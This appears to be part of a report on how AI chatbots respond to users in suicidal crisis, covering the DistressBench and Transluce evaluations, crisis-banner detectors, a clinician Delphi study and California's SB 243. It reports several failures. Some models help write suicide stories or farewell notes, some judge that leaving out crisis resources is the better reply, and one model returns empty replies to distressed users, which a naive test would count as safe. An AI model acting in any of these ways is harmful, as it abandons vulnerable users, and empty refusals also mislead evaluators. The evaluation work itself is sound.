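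The five models are now dated. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 leading models for the company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and, for each one, specified what a good reply should contain, usually about ten items weighted by importance. This lets the test score replies on the particular safety step that a situation requires, whereas VERA-MH applies the same scoring guide to every conversation.

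Three language models then judged whether each reply met each item. The median model earned 71.4% of the available credit and the best 88.4%. The table shows the scores by type of item.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
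| Offer usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models were good at avoiding harm but much less good at taking useful steps. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item on recognising the crisis, it missed at least one item on resources. Even the strongest model did this in 15.9% of such conversations.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete replies and found that 94.5% of the conversations had still offered some route to human help. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice, such as naming a hotline but leaving out a safety step that the clinician considered necessary. Only 5.5% offered no route, which is about 2% of all the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis. Another 12.5% had offered help earlier but not in the final reply, the only one the judges scored.

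The gap also depends on whether the clinicians' or the models' standard is right. When Rein and colleagues showed models two finished replies, the models could usually identify the one that met a clinician's requirement, but often chose the other as the better reply. 39.4% of the models' explanations about missing resources described leaving them out as the better choice. The models' judgement may be poor, or the clinicians may have asked for more than a user in that situation needs, and the test can't show which. Longer replies also tended to score higher, so part of a model's score may reflect length. Lowering a detection threshold won't help when a model has already detected the crisis and still chooses a reply without the hotline.

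A safety filter can also fail by reacting to the wrong sign. One of the 25 models returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations that followed a pattern of escalating distress, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have given the model credit for those empty replies.

### A banner that doesn't depend on the reply

Developers can partly protect users from a bad reply by having a separate detector trigger the crisis banner, instead of relying on the model that writes the answer. If the detector works, the crisis line number appears even when the model's reply omits it. The research organisation Transluce used simulated users in crisis to compare consumer apps with the versions of the same models that companies sell to developers. Apart from the banners, the apps were not generally safer than the developer versions.

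Transluce's evaluation, published in August 2026, covered 77 versions of models from eight companies and more than 50,000 conversations. Recent models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide, and they connected users to human support far more often than models such as GPT-4o had. The remaining problems tended to occur when a model treated a dangerous situation as a practical task. Some models would help a user write a story about suicide even when details suggested the story was about the user, and in rare cases they helped write farewell notes. A separate detector that flags fiction about suicide, like Anthropic's, could display a crisis number in some of these cases.

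The detector and the reply still need separate tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model in late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer simulated conversations. Those figures measure Claude's replies, not how often the banner appears for users who need it.

### Letting experts choose the triggers

A developer could ask clinicians which warning signs call for which response, instead of deriving a trigger from scores. Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues did this in *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions*. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before each new round. They recruited 52 experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and 39 completed both rounds.

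In the first round, the experts rated a draft list of 14 risk areas and suggested changes. They thought a chatbot should look for signs of distress and not attempt a diagnosis, so they replaced diagnoses with symptoms, changing "depressive disorders" to "depressive symptoms". An area stayed on the list only if at least 70% of the experts rated its relevance 4 or 5 out of 5 and the ratings varied little. In the second round, the experts chose the minimum response to each area from six options, and the most common choice became the recommendation.

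| Minimum response | Warning areas |
|---|---|
| Give emergency contact information | Suicidal thoughts; suicidal intent or attempts; harassment and abuse |
| Suggest a mental health professional | Depressive symptoms; self-harm; psychotic symptoms; aggression towards others; eating disorders; bullying; substance addiction; behavioural addictions; post-traumatic stress symptoms |
| Offer self-help techniques | Anxious symptoms |
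| Listen with empathy | Isolation and lack of social support |

Under this scheme, Ruth's total of 14 would not matter. Her possible suicidal thoughts would call for emergency contact information. Without them, her depressive symptoms would lead to a suggestion to see a professional. A suicidal user gets the crisis response however mild their other symptoms are, so the scheme avoids the main weakness of using a depression score as a crisis trigger.

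The study is weaker at handling differences in severity within a category. Mild worry and disabling anxiety both lead to self-help, although a GAD-7 score would separate them. The experts deliberately distinguished suicidal thoughts from suicidal intent but assigned both the same response. The strongest response they could choose was to provide contact information, so the study offers no guidance on when to connect a user to a counsellor or alert a relative.

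About 94% of the panel worked in Italy, and nearly two thirds had five years of experience or less. The experts agreed closely on which areas were most serious, but that doesn't show that their recommendations help users. The published account is also inconsistent, since the text lists psychosis among the areas the experts removed but the final table ranks it third.

The scheme also doesn't specify how certain a chatbot must be that a warning sign is present. A developer could take the experts' list of actions and use the cost rule to choose a threshold probability for each. The detector would still need testing, and Bolpagni and colleagues warn that language models may have trouble making some of the distinctions, such as whether self-harm is a suicide attempt.

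### What California requires

California's SB 243 (2025) bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to crisis services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must publish their protocols, and individuals can sue for damages of at least $1,000.

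Which chatbots the bill covers is less clear. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill contrasts products marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.ai, with general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Many of the conversations that worry clinicians take place on general-use models.

None of these duties sets a score or a probability at which the operator must act, so a company could comply with a broad trigger like Anthropic's or a much narrower one. These provisions require a referral to a crisis line, the mildest form of escalation, but they don't require a human to review the conversation or contact the user.

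The same analysis describes a yearly report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must include the number of crisis referrals and the operator's procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals is a poor measure of how accurately a chatbot detects risk. An operator that showed a crisis-line number to every user would report a large total. A small total could mean that the detector missed most at-risk users or that few users were at risk.

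According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to submit their systems to regular outside audits. The reported frequency would have depended on each company's own detector, so it would have had the same uncertainty as OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users. The audits could have been more useful than these reports if the auditors had also examined conversations that the detector did not flag.
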